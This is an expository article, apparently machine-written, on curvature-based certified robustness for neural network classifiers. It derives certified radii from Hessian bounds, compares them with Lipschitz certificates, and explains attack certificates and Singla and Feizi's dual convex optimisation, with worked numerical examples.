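# Curvature-based certified robustness: bounding a neural network's Hessian to certify its predictions and to train it

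## What a robustness certificate promises, and what curvature means

Curvature-based certified robustness is a family of methods for proving that no small change to an input can alter the class a neural network assigns to it. The proofs rely on a bound on the network's curvature, which is how fast the slope of its output can change as the input changes. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the approach for neural networks. They provided a certificate, a way to compute the curvature bound from the network's weights alone, and a training method that keeps the bound small. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the numerical search behind that certificate with a formula and built the bound layer by layer. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End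 Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, extended the approach to the third derivative. An older and simpler kind of proof bounds only the slope, so the case for using curvature depends on how much the second derivative adds to that proof and what drawbacks it brings.

### Attacks, defences and proofs

A classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the prediction wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), traces the discovery to two groups working independently. Biggio and colleagues treated evading a classifier as a minimisation problem, and Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small to see could fool deep image classifiers. Such perturbations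 take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, so a classifier can do well on randomly noisy images and still be vulnerable to them.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst perturbations an attack can find. Finding the very worst one is a hard optimisation problem that the attack solves only approximately, so training minimises an underestimate of the true worst-case loss. A better attack may then find perturbations that the first one missed, as has happened repeatedly. Singla and Feizi cite Athalye and colleagues, who in 2018 broke most of the empirical defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, by tailoring an attack to each.

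A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every perturbation below a stated size. Exact methods determine whether each input has a harmful perturbation. For networks with the common ReLU activation, this problem is NP-complete, so no fast general algorithm is known. Conservative methods need less computation, but they either prove that no harmful perturbation exists or return no verdict, sometimes even when the input is safe. Curvature certificates are generally conservative.

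As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network is confidently wrong about an image, it stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Robustness and certifiability are also different properties. A network may be very hard to fool without there being any way to prove it, while a linear classifier always has an exact certificate, though the neighbourhood it covers may be tiny.

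### Margin, radius and certified accuracy

Let $x$ be an input whose correct class is $y$, and let $t$ be some other class. The margin $f(x)$ is the score of $y$ minus the score of $t$. It is positive when $y$ has the higher score, and the points where it equals zero form the decision boundary between the two classes. Robustness against $t$ is measured by the distance from $x$ to the nearest point on this boundary.

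Measuring the size of a perturbation $\delta$ requires a norm. The $\ell_2$ norm is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is its largest entry in absolute value. The two can differ greatly on images. The handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so a change of 0.1 in every pixel has $\ell_\infty$ norm 0.1 but $\ell_2$ norm 2.8, while a change of 1 in a single pixel has norm 1 in both. Singla and Feizi use an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.58 in their main comparison. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a guarantee at that radius covers any change to a single pixel, but only changes of up to about 0.056 per pixel when all pixels change by the same amount.

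A certified radius comes with a proof that no perturbation smaller than it can change the predicted class. With more than two classes, the proof has to hold against every rival, so the radius is the smallest of the per-class radii. The rival with the closest score may not have the closest boundary. Suppose the runner-up class (the one with the second-largest score) trails the predicted class by a margin of 1, and this margin can shrink by at most 0.5 per unit of movement. Its boundary is then at least 2 away. A third class trails by 1.5, but its margin shrinks by 3 per unit in some direction, so its boundary is only 0.5 away. A radius of 2 is therefore valid against the runner-up, but a perturbation just larger than 0.5 can still change the prediction to the third class.

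Entesari and colleagues take the minimum over all other classes. Singla and Feizi certify against only the runner-up unless they state otherwise, so their percentages are upper bounds on what the same certificate would give against all classes.

Certified accuracy at radius $\rho$ is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius exceeds $\rho$. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, since some inputs without a certificate are robust. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound, because any input that the attack causes the network to misclassify is not robust. The gap between the two bounds can be wide.

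### The simplest certificate

Suppose the margin never changes by more than $L$ per unit of input change:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the margin. A move from $x$ to $x+\delta$ can then cost at most $L\|\delta\|$, which gives

$$f(x+\delta) \ge f(x) - L\,\|\delta\|.$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as $\|\delta\| < f(x)/L$, so the certified radius against class $t$ is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. Once $L$ is available, computing this radius takes a single evaluation of the network.

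Brau and colleagues write this certificate with an extra $\sqrt{2}$ in the denominator, as do Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) in their review of the field, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Their constant applies to the whole vector of scores. If that vector moves by a distance $d$, one score can rise by $d/\sqrt{2}$ while another falls by the same amount, which changes the difference between them by $\sqrt{2}\,d$.

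A large margin alone does not show that a prediction is robust. Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes every margin 100 times larger, but it does the same to $L$ and leaves the boundary where it was. The strength of the certificate therefore also depends on how tight a value of $L$ is available, and tight values are hard to compute. One method that needs little computation uses the operator norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector and equals its largest singular value. Multiplying these norms together with the largest slopes of the activation functions between the layers gives a valid $L$ for the scores, but usually one that is far too large. For example, suppose one matrix triples the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next halves the first and triples the second. The product of their norms is 9, but together they stretch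 every vector by a factor of only 1.5.

Even an exact $L$ can give a certified radius much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. Suppose the margin is $f(x) = \tanh(x)$, an S-shaped curve that is steepest at the boundary, $x = 0$, where its slope is 1, and almost flat beyond $x = 2$. At $x = 2$ the margin is 0.964, and since $L = 1$, the certified radius is also 0.964, less than half the true distance of 2. A proof that uses only $L$ must allow for the margin falling at slope 1 from the start, but the actual slope is about 0.07 at $x = 2$ and reaches 1 only at the boundary.

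Entesari and colleagues recover part of the lost radius with an anchored Lipschitz constant, which fixes one of the two points in the Lipschitz definition at $x$. For tanh at $x=2$, this constant is below 0.582, which raises the radius to about 1.66. The calculation still doesn't use the slope at $x$, the easiest number to obtain. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing a network's derivatives, gives it exactly.

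The slope at one point can't certify nearby points without a bound on how quickly the slope can change. For tanh, the second derivative never exceeds 0.770 in absolute value, so a slope of 0.07 needs at least 1.2 units of travel to reach 1. Using this limit to bound the slope at each distance gives a certified radius of about 1.49, which is about 50% larger than the radius from a global slope bound alone. Entesari and Fazlyab note that gradient information helps most where the local slope is far below the global $L$ and the curvature is moderate; where the slope already equals $L$, it gives no improvement.

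### Gradient, Hessian and eigenvalues

An image can change in hundreds of directions, so we need many-dimensional versions of slope and curvature. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of the margin's partial derivatives, one per pixel, and a small step $\delta$ changes the margin by roughly $\nabla f(x)^\top \delta$. Among steps of $\ell_2$ length $\varepsilon$, the most harmful one points against the gradient and lowers the margin by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every pixel may move by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its own derivative, which lowers the margin by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives. In the $\ell_2$ case, the Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the input space, as Luo and colleagues set out.

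The Hessian $\nabla^2 f(x)$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, 784 by 784 for an MNIST digit. The margin's curvature at $x$ along a unit vector $v$ is its second derivative in that direction, $v^\top \nabla^2 f(x)\, v$. Because the matrix is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the curvature along each one equals its eigenvalue. In any other direction the curvature is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. For example, the function $x_1^2 - 3x_2^2$ has eigenvalues 2 and −6, so it bends upwards along the first axis and downwards, three times as sharply, along the second. Halfway between the axes the curvature is −2.

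For a symmetric matrix the operator norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue, 6 in this example. A curvature bound $K$ is a number that this norm provably never exceeds at any input. An equivalent statement is that the gradient has Lipschitz constant at most $K$:

$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\|_2 \le K\,\|x - x'\|_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Downward bending threatens a prediction, while a margin that bends upwards falls more slowly than its slope at $x$ suggests. $K$ limits bending in both directions. It doesn't have to be the true maximum curvature, which is infeasible to compute for a deep network. A value ten times too large still gives a valid proof, but with a smaller radius.

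### Why the activations must be smooth

A finite $K$ exists only if the slope changes at a finite rate, which depends on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that a network applies to each neuron's value. The most common choice, ReLU, returns $\max(0, x)$. Its slope is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$, with a kink at zero. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) explains that a ReLU network is an affine function of its input while the pattern of active and inactive neurons stays the same, so its Hessian is zero wherever it exists. The paper adds that differences taken across a kink can still be nonzero.

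Taking $K = 0$ from that Hessian would produce false proofs. Consider the margin $f(x) = 1 - 10\max(0, x - 0.5)$ at $x = 0$. The margin is 1, the slope is 0 and the second derivative is 0 everywhere except at the kink, so a curvature certificate with $K = 0$ would certify the prediction at any distance, even though it flips at $x = 0.6$. The correct value of $K$ is infinite, because the slope jumps by 10 over an arbitrarily short distance.

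Smoothing ReLU's kink keeps curvature low only if the smoothing is gradual. The softplus function, $\log(1+e^x)$, is a smooth approximation of ReLU. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) uses a scaled version, $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha x})$, that approaches ReLU as $\alpha$ grows. Its second derivative peaks at $\alpha/4$, so its maximum curvature grows without limit as it gets closer to ReLU.

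Singla and Feizi worked out the ranges for three smooth activations:

| Activation | Largest slope | Range of the second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 1 | 0 to 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | −0.096 to 0.096 |
| Tanh | 1 | −0.770 to 0.770 |
| ReLU (for contrast) | 1 | 0 away from the kink, undefined at it |

Other smooth activations, such as GELU and Swish, also work, because the argument requires only finite bounds on the first and second derivatives. The smoothness requirement means that an existing ReLU network cannot be given a curvature certificate directly. For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi constructed a quadratic function that provably stays below the margin and can be used in its place, but their general method does not cover ReLU.

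### Curvature in the input, not in the weights

Much of the deep-learning literature uses "curvature" for the Hessian of the training loss with respect to the weights. This matrix describes how the loss curves as the weights change, with the data held fixed. Small values mean a flat minimum, which researchers associate with better performance on unseen data. A certificate concerns how a fixed network responds to changes in an image, and this Hessian gives no bound on that.

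Curvature in the inputs is easily confused with curvature in the weights. Yu and colleagues, for example, study adversarial robustness and the activation's second derivative, but explain their findings through the Hessian in the weights. They ran adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets with activations of varying sharpness, one run per setting. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, was best when the activation's second derivative peaked between 4 and 10, and their measure of weight-space curvature was lowest in the same range. These results don't certify any predictions. A peak of 4 is sixteen times that of ordinary softplus, and for given weights Singla and Feizi's bound $K$ for deep networks grows in proportion to that peak, so a sharper activation that helps against known attacks may well shrink the certifiable radius.

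## Turning a curvature bound into a certified radius

Singla and Feizi compute a curvature bound $K$ for the margin between the correct class and one rival class from the network's weights. Given $K$, a certificate requires only two more numbers: the margin $f$ at the input $x$ and the length of its gradient there, $G = \|\nabla f(x)\|_2$.

The running example is an input with $f = 1$ and $G = 1$, for a margin whose Lipschitz constant is $L = 2$. The Lipschitz certificate gives this input a radius of $f/L = 0.5$.

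### How far the margin can fall

Move away from $x$ in a straight line along a unit vector $u$, and let $\varphi(s) = f(x + su)$ be the margin after a distance $s$. At the start its slope is $\nabla f(x)^\top u$, which is never below $-G$. Over a distance $s$ the gradient changes by at most $Ks$, because $K$ is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient. The slope after a distance $s$ is therefore at least $-G - Ks$, and adding up the slopes from 0 to $r$ gives

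$$f(x + ru) \;\ge\; f - \int_0^r (G + Ks)\,ds \;=\; f - Gr - \tfrac{1}{2}Kr^2.$$

With $K = 0.5$, for instance, the margin is still at least $1 - 0.5 - 0.0625 = 0.4375$ at distance 0.5, where the Lipschitz bound has dropped to zero.

Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, reach the quadratic term through Taylor's theorem with an exact remainder:

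$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top\delta + \int_0^1 (1-t)\,\delta^\top \nabla^2 f(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt.$$

The product $\delta^\top \nabla^2 f\,\delta$ is never below $-K\|\delta\|^2$, and the weights $1-t$ integrate to one half, so the remainder is at least $-\tfrac{1}{2}K\|\delta\|^2$.

Entesari and colleagues work with differences between gradients instead, so the network can be slightly less smooth. For example, the ELU activation in its usual form equals $z$ for positive $z$ and $e^z - 1$ for negative $z$. Its slope is continuous, but its second derivative jumps at zero. A proof that needs the Hessian everywhere therefore fails, but the gradient argument still works. The gradient argument also compares every gradient with the one at $x$, so it needs only a version of $K$ anchored at $x$, which is often smaller.

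### Solving for the radius

The lower bound decreases as $r$ grows, so the margin must be positive at every distance before the bound reaches zero. Setting $f - Gr - \tfrac{1}{2}Kr^2 = 0$ gives a quadratic equation with one positive root:

$$r = \frac{-G + \sqrt{G^2 + 2Kf}}{K} = \frac{2f}{G + \sqrt{G^2 + 2Kf}}.$$

The first form is the closed-form radius of Entesari and colleagues, who define the margin with the opposite sign. The second form equals the first but is less prone to rounding error when $K$ is tiny, because the first then subtracts two nearly equal quantities and divides the result by a number close to zero.

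In the example, the radius is 0.828 at $K = 0.5$, 0.5 at $K = 4$ and 0.358 at $K = 10$. For very large $K$ it approaches $\sqrt{2f/K}$, so a bound 100 times too large shrinks the radius about tenfold, whereas an $L$ 100 times too large shrinks the Lipschitz radius 100-fold. Still, Singla and Feizi warn that a curvature bound far above the true curvature makes the certificate vacuous, and bounds for deep networks can be many times too large.

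With several classes, each rival class has its own $f$, $G$ and $K$, and the certified radius is the smallest of the radii computed for the rivals. Ten classes therefore require nine gradients. Each radius depends on the curvature of the difference between two scores, so, as Mustafa and colleagues point out, the scores themselves may curve sharply provided that they curve in the same way.

The radius $r$ is the largest that can be certified using only $f$, $G$ and $K$. For example, the margin $f - Gs - \tfrac{1}{2}Ks^2$, which depends on a single coordinate $s$, has exactly the assumed value, gradient and curvature, and its boundary is exactly at $r$. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the network, such as the evaluations at other points used in Singla and Feizi's convex optimisation.

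*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) derived the square-root formula before it was used for certification. That version applies to the training loss as a function of the input, and uses the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at $x$ in place of $K$. It gives only an estimate because it assumes that the loss is close to quadratic around $x$, while the curvature can increase between $x$ and the boundary. Replacing the local eigenvalue with a curvature bound that holds everywhere makes the result provable.

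The formula assumes the worst case, in which the steepest descent and the strongest bending are in the same direction. In a real network, the two directions may differ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient of a CIFAR-10 classifier's loss and the direction of largest curvature. It averaged 0.43 before they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples and 0.90 afterwards, against about 0.02 for two random directions. If the example's margin were exactly quadratic, with a strongest downward curvature of 0.5, their upper bound on the distance to the boundary would be 1.32 for a cosine of 0.43 and 0.89 for a cosine of 0.90. The certified radius of 0.828 would then be close to the true distance for the fine-tuned network. In practice, most of the slack probably comes from $K$ itself.

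A bound on the curvature near $x$ can remove some of that slack. Mustafa and colleagues prove that the distance to the boundary is at least

$$\max_{R>0}\,\min\left\{R,\; \frac{f}{G + \tfrac{1}{2}R\,K_R}\right\},$$

where $K_R$ bounds the curvature within distance $R$ of the input. If $K_R$ is the same for every $R$, the best choice of $R$ is the closed-form radius. Otherwise the gain can be large. Suppose the example's curvature reaches 10 somewhere far away but stays below 1 within a distance of 0.7. Choosing $R = 0.7$ makes the fraction $1/1.35 = 0.74$, so the certified radius is 0.7, almost twice the 0.358 that the global bound gives. The difficulty is to find a provable $K_R$. In their own training method, Mustafa and colleagues substitute the curvature at the input for the maximum over the neighbourhood, which gives up the guarantee.

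### When curvature beats the Lipschitz constant

Both certificates follow a lower bound on the margin until it reaches zero. The Lipschitz bound is the straight line $f - Lr$. The curvature bound starts with the gentler slope $-G$ but steepens as it goes, so it begins above the line and eventually crosses it. As Entesari and Fazlyab show, the crossing is at

$$r = \frac{2(L - G)}{K},$$

which is $2/K$ in the example. At $K = 0.5$ the curves cross at a distance of 4, long after the Lipschitz line has reached zero, so curvature gives the larger radius. At $K = 10$ they cross at 0.2, while both bounds are still positive, and from there the curvature bound falls faster.

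The condition of Entesari and colleagues for curvature to win follows from this picture. Let $r_0$ be the Lipschitz radius. The curvature radius is at least as large exactly when the curvature bound is not yet negative at $r_0$, which means

$$K \le \frac{2(f - G r_0)}{r_0^2}.$$

In the example the right-hand side is $2 \times 0.5/0.25 = 4$, and at $K = 4$ both radii are 0.5. With a single rival, substituting $r_0 = f/L$ gives the threshold $2L(L-G)/f$. A larger margin therefore makes the condition harder to meet, because the quadratic term grows over a longer distance before the Lipschitz line reaches zero. If the example's margin were 4 instead of 1, the curvature radius would be larger only for $K$ below 1.

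With several rivals, $r_0$ is the smallest of their Lipschitz radii, and every rival must meet the condition at that distance. This is easier than beating the Lipschitz certificate for each rival separately. If the example also has a second rival with $f = 3$, $G = 1$, $L = 2$ and $K = 10$, that rival's Lipschitz radius is 1.5 and its curvature radius is only 0.68. The curvature radius is still more than the 0.5 that the first rival allows, so the second rival does not reduce the overall radius.

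Nothing forces a choice between the two bounds. Entesari and Fazlyab compute both and keep the better one at each distance, at almost no extra cost. Applying the two limits to the slope does better still. At distance $s$ the margin can fall no faster than $G + Ks$ and no faster than $L$, so the smaller of the two applies. If the slope limit reaches $L$ before the margin runs out, the radius becomes

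$$r = \frac{f}{L} + \frac{(L-G)^2}{2KL}.$$

| $K$ | Lipschitz radius | Curvature radius | Radius from both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.358 | 0.525 |

Even a poor $K$ thus adds something to a Lipschitz certificate, though at $K = 10$ the gain is only 5%.

Entesari and colleagues report that their condition held for every CIFAR-10 test image on a network of six fully connected layers. They had trained that network with a penalty on its curvature bound, so the result shows that training can bring $K$ below the threshold, but it isn't evidence about networks trained without such a penalty. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports that Singla and Feizi's method gives larger certificates than global Lipschitz bounds do, specifically for shallow networks.

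The third-derivative method of Entesari and Fazlyab adds another curve to the comparison. It uses the actual Hessian at $x$, together with a limit $M$ on how fast the Hessian can change. If $\nu$ is the strongest downward curvature at $x$ (zero if the margin bends downwards in no direction), the margin at distance $r$ is at least

$$f - Gr - \tfrac{1}{2}\nu r^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}Mr^3.$$

This bound is tighter than the quadratic bound up to a distance of $3(K-\nu)/M$. With $K = 4$, $\nu = 1$ and $M = 2$, the example's radius rises from 0.5 to about 0.67. The bound requires computing an eigenvalue at every input and a provable value of $M$, which is harder to obtain than $K$.

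### Other norms

The derivation hardly changes for perturbations measured in another $\ell_p$ norm. Hölder's inequality, which bounds an inner product by the product of two norms, requires the gradient's length in the dual norm $\ell_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The dual of $\ell_2$ is $\ell_2$ itself, and the dual of $\ell_\infty$ is $\ell_1$, the sum of absolute values. The closed-form radius keeps its shape, with $G = \|\nabla f(x)\|_q$ and a constant $K$ that satisfies

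$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x')\|_q \le K\,\|x - x'\|_p \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

Most methods for computing $K$ supply only the $\ell_2$ version. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore convert it. If each of $n$ pixels moves by at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation has $\ell_2$ length at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, so the margin is at least

$$f - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}Kn\varepsilon^2.$$

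For a 784-pixel digit with the example's values and $K = 0.5$, the certified change per pixel depends on how the gradient is spread over the image. If the gradient has the same magnitude at every pixel, its $\ell_1$ norm is 28 and the certified change is 0.030, which is the $\ell_2$ radius divided by 28. If the gradient is nonzero at only one pixel, its $\ell_1$ norm is 1 and the certified change rises to 0.069.

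### A distance within which an attack must exist

The same bound on bending also works in the other direction. Step directly against the gradient, and the slope starts at $-G$ and can recover by at most $Ks$ after a distance $s$. The margin along this path is therefore at most

$$f - Gr + \tfrac{1}{2}Kr^2.$$

This upper bound is lowest at $r = G/K$, where it equals $f - G^2/(2K)$. If $G^2 \ge 2Kf$, it gets down to zero, and it first does so at

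$$r = \frac{G - \sqrt{G^2 - 2Kf}}{K}.$$

The decision boundary is at most this far away. When $G^2$ is strictly greater than $2Kf$, a slightly longer step is guaranteed to change the prediction. Entesari and colleagues call the result an attack certificate. It includes the perturbation, a single step against the gradient, so no search is needed. One rival class is enough, because the input is misclassified if any rival scores higher than the correct class. The attack radius is the smallest value among the rivals that meet the condition.

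At $K = 0.25$, the example's certified radius is 0.899 and its attack radius is 1.172, so the true distance to the boundary lies between them. At $K = 0.5$, the attack radius is 2. Above that, the condition fails because the upper bound on the margin starts rising before it reaches zero, so we can't tell from the bound whether the margin itself reaches zero.

Entesari and colleagues used both certificates on a six-layer, curvature-penalised network for CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). The network classified 56.19% of the 10,000 test images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 47.16%. They found attack certificates for 808 images, and for 645 of these the attack radius was at most 36/255. Those 645 images are provably not robust at this radius, so the network's certified accuracy could not exceed $56.19 - 6.45 = 49.74\%$ with any certifier.

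Projected gradient descent (PGD), an ordinary attack that takes many small steps and keeps the perturbation within the allowed radius, gave a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than the attack certificates did. It reduced accuracy to 48.46%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 47.16% and 48.46%. PGD fooled the network on 773 images, 128 more than the attack certificates covered. Attack certificates have the advantage of using a formula instead of a search, but they can cover few images. On a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, Entesari and colleagues obtained them for only about 150 of some 5,000 correctly classified images, all with radii below 0.07.

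### The limits of zero curvature and zero gradient

As $K$ shrinks to zero, the second form of the radius tends to $2f/(G + G) = f/G$, and so does the attack radius. For a linear margin, $f/G$ is the exact distance to the boundary, and Brau and colleagues cite this closed-form distance for linear classifiers. The Lipschitz certificate is also exact for a linear margin, because the slope is the same everywhere and so $L = G$.

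For any positive $K$, the certified radius is below $f/G$, and the attack radius, where it exists, is above $f/G$. Knowing the gradient and the curvature can therefore improve on the Lipschitz radius by a factor of at most $L/G$ (2 in the example), however small $K$ is. When $K$ is small, curvature reduces the radius by about $Kf^2/(2G^3)$. Because $G$ is cubed, the radius is much more sensitive to errors in $K$ when $G$ is small.

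At the other extreme, where the gradient at the input is zero, the radius is $\sqrt{2f/K}$. With $f = 1$ and $K = 0.5$, that gives 2, four times the Lipschitz radius. The formula is valid only if the gradient of this margin at this input is zero, which is not guaranteed even when the network is well trained.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found this mistake in a published certificate. Walter and colleagues bounded the rise in a network's loss using only curvature terms, on the grounds that training had reached a minimum. At a minimum, the average gradient over the training data is zero, but the gradients for individual examples can be nonzero and cancel out. Opazo's counterexample has three training points at the same input, two with one label and one with the other. The best classifier assigns probability 2/3 to the majority label. Moving the input from 1 to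 0.99 raises the loss for that label by more than 210 times the certificate's bound.

The error is also large in trained networks. In five CIFAR-10 classifiers, Opazo shifted the feature vector entering the last layer by a thousandth of its length, in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The loss rose by more than the curvature-only expression in all 10,240 combinations of network and image. The missing gradient term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term that Walter and colleagues had kept. Opazo's corrected certificate restores the gradient and has the same form as $2f/(G + \sqrt{G^2 + 2Kf})$, with the tolerated rise in loss in place of the margin. In the worked example, leaving out $G$ would raise the radius at $K = 0.5$ from 0.828 to 2, even though a linear margin with the same value and gradient reaches its boundary at a distance of 1.

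## Finding the nearest boundary point by convex optimisation

The closed-form radius uses the margin and gradient only at the input, so it relies on worst-case assumptions about the network everywhere else. Singla and Feizi's original certificate, CRC (Curvature-based Robustness Certificate), also evaluates the network at other points as it searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. For some inputs it finds that point and proves that none is nearer, so the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary.

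Let $x_0$ be the input and $f$ its margin against one rival class. The problem is

$$p^* = \min_x\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x) = 0,$$

and the true distance to the boundary is $D = \sqrt{2p^*}$. The difficulty is the constraint. The boundary is a curved surface in hundreds of dimensions, and many of its points may be nearer to $x_0$ than all their neighbours are. An ordinary search can settle on any of these. The distance it finds is then an upper bound on $D$, which is no use as a certificate.

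### The dual problem

Singla and Feizi move the constraint into the objective by means of a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$, a number that sets how heavily the margin counts against the distance:

$$d(\eta) = \min_x \left[\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - x_0\|^2 + \eta f(x)\right].$$

On the boundary $f(x) = 0$, so the bracket equals half the squared distance. The bracket's minimum over all $x$ can't exceed its minimum over boundary points, so $d(\eta) \le p^*$, and $D \ge \sqrt{2d(\eta)}$ whenever $d(\eta)$ is positive. The dual problem is to find the multiplier $\eta$ that gives the largest lower bound on $p^*$, written $d^*$.

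The inequality holds for any network and any $\eta$, but to use it we need the global minimum of the bracket. A local minimum could be higher and would overstate the distance. Suppose that at every input the eigenvalues of the Hessian $\nabla^2 f$ lie between $m < 0$ and $M > 0$, where $M$ is now a limit on upward curvature, not on the third derivative. The bracket's own Hessian is $I + \eta\nabla^2 f(x)$, with eigenvalues $1 + \eta\lambda$ for each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $\nabla^2 f$. For positive $\eta$ the smallest possible value is $1 + \eta m$, which is non-negative up to $\eta = -1/m$. For negative $\eta$ it is $1 + \eta M$, which is non-negative down to $\eta = -1/M$. So for

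$$-\frac{1}{M} \le \eta \le -\frac{1}{m}$$

the bracket is convex in $x$, and every local minimum is global. The squared distance contributes a curvature of 1 in every direction, and in this range that is enough to cancel any bending of the margin in the wrong direction.

For a correctly classified input, we only need to consider positive multipliers. The function $d$ is concave because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in $\eta$. Its slope at $\eta$ is $f(x_\eta)$, the margin at the minimiser $x_\eta$. At $\eta = 0$ the minimiser is $x_0$ and the slope is $f(x_0) > 0$, so the maximum is at some positive $\eta$. Therefore only the limit $m$ on downward curvature affects the certificate. If we use the symmetric curvature bound $K$ in place of $-m$, the useful range of $\eta$ is from 0 to $1/K$.

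### When the solution is provably the nearest point

As $\eta$ grows, $x_\eta$ moves away from $x_0$ towards lower margins. If $x_\eta$ lies on the boundary for some allowed $\eta$, then $f(x_\eta) = 0$ and $d(\eta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x_\eta - x_0\|^2$. By the dual bound, no boundary point is closer to $x_0$ than $x_\eta$ is, so $x_\eta$ is a nearest boundary point. This result and the convex range for $\eta$ make up Singla and Feizi's Theorem 1.

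We can work out when this happens. At the minimiser the bracket's gradient is zero, so $x_\eta - x_0 = -\eta\nabla f(x_\eta)$ and the distance travelled is $\eta\|\nabla f(x_\eta)\|$. Since $\eta$ can't exceed $1/K$, the search can reach the nearest boundary point $x^*$ only if

$$K D \le \|\nabla f(x^*)\|.$$

The converse also holds. The line from $x_0$ to $x^*$ meets the boundary at a right angle, so $x^*$ satisfies the zero-gradient condition with $\eta = D/\|\nabla f(x^*)\|$. If $\eta \le 1/K$, the inner problem is convex and $x^*$ solves it. CRC therefore succeeds when $K$ is small, the input is close to the boundary, and the margin has a large gradient at $x^*$.

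The point $x^*$ isn't known in advance, but the margin and gradient at $x_0$ are sometimes enough to guarantee success. If $G = \|\nabla f(x_0)\|$, the gradient at $x^*$ has length at least $G - KD$, so $D \le G/(2K)$ guarantees success. The attack certificate's upper bound on $D$ meets this condition whenever $K \le 3G^2/(8f(x_0))$. For an input with $f(x_0) = G = 1$, this holds for any $K$ up to 0.375.

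### When the search stops short

If the margin at $x_\eta$ is still positive when $\eta$ reaches $1/K$, the dual optimum is at that end of the range. Call the solution there $\hat{x}$. Then

$$d^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{x} - x_0\|^2 + \frac{f(\hat{x})}{K}.$$

Singla and Feizi define CRC as the distance $\|\hat{x} - x_0\|$ whether or not $\hat{x}$ is on the boundary. Because the second term is positive, this distance is smaller than $\sqrt{2d^*}$, which is no larger than $D$. The reported radius is therefore valid, but the dual value gives a larger valid radius, $\sqrt{2d^*}$.

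Sometimes it throws away nearly all of it. Take the margin $f(x) = \tanh(x)$ again, with $K = 0.770$:

| | Input at $x = 1$ | Input at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz radius | 0.762 | 0.964 |
| Closed-form curvature radius | 0.963 | 1.493 |
| Distance to the dual solution (CRC) | 1.000 | 0.114 |
| Dual bound $\sqrt{2d^*}$ | 1.000 | 1.579 |
| True distance | 1 | 2 |

The slope at the boundary is 1. From $x = 1$ we have $KD = 0.77$, so the search reaches the boundary and the certificate is exact. From $x = 2$ we have $KD = 1.54$, and the search stops at 1.886, close to where it started. The distance it covers is a worse certificate than the plain Lipschitz radius. The best provable bound in the column is $\sqrt{2d^*}$, which needs no further optimisation.

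That $\sqrt{2d^*}$ beats the closed-form radius $r$ here is no accident, because it can never be smaller. At distance $s$ from $x_0$ the margin is at least $f(x_0) - Gs - \tfrac{1}{2}Ks^2$, which reaches zero at $s = r$. Choose $\eta = r/(G + Kr)$, which is at most $1/K$. The bracket at distance $s$ is then at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 + \eta\left(f(x_0) - Gs - \tfrac{1}{2}Ks^2\right).$$

For this $\eta$, the expression is a convex quadratic in $s$. Its minimum is at $s = r$, where the part in parentheses is zero and the value is $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2$. (If $G = 0$, the expression equals $\tfrac{1}{2}r^2$ at every $s$.) So $d^* \ge d(\eta) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}r^2$.

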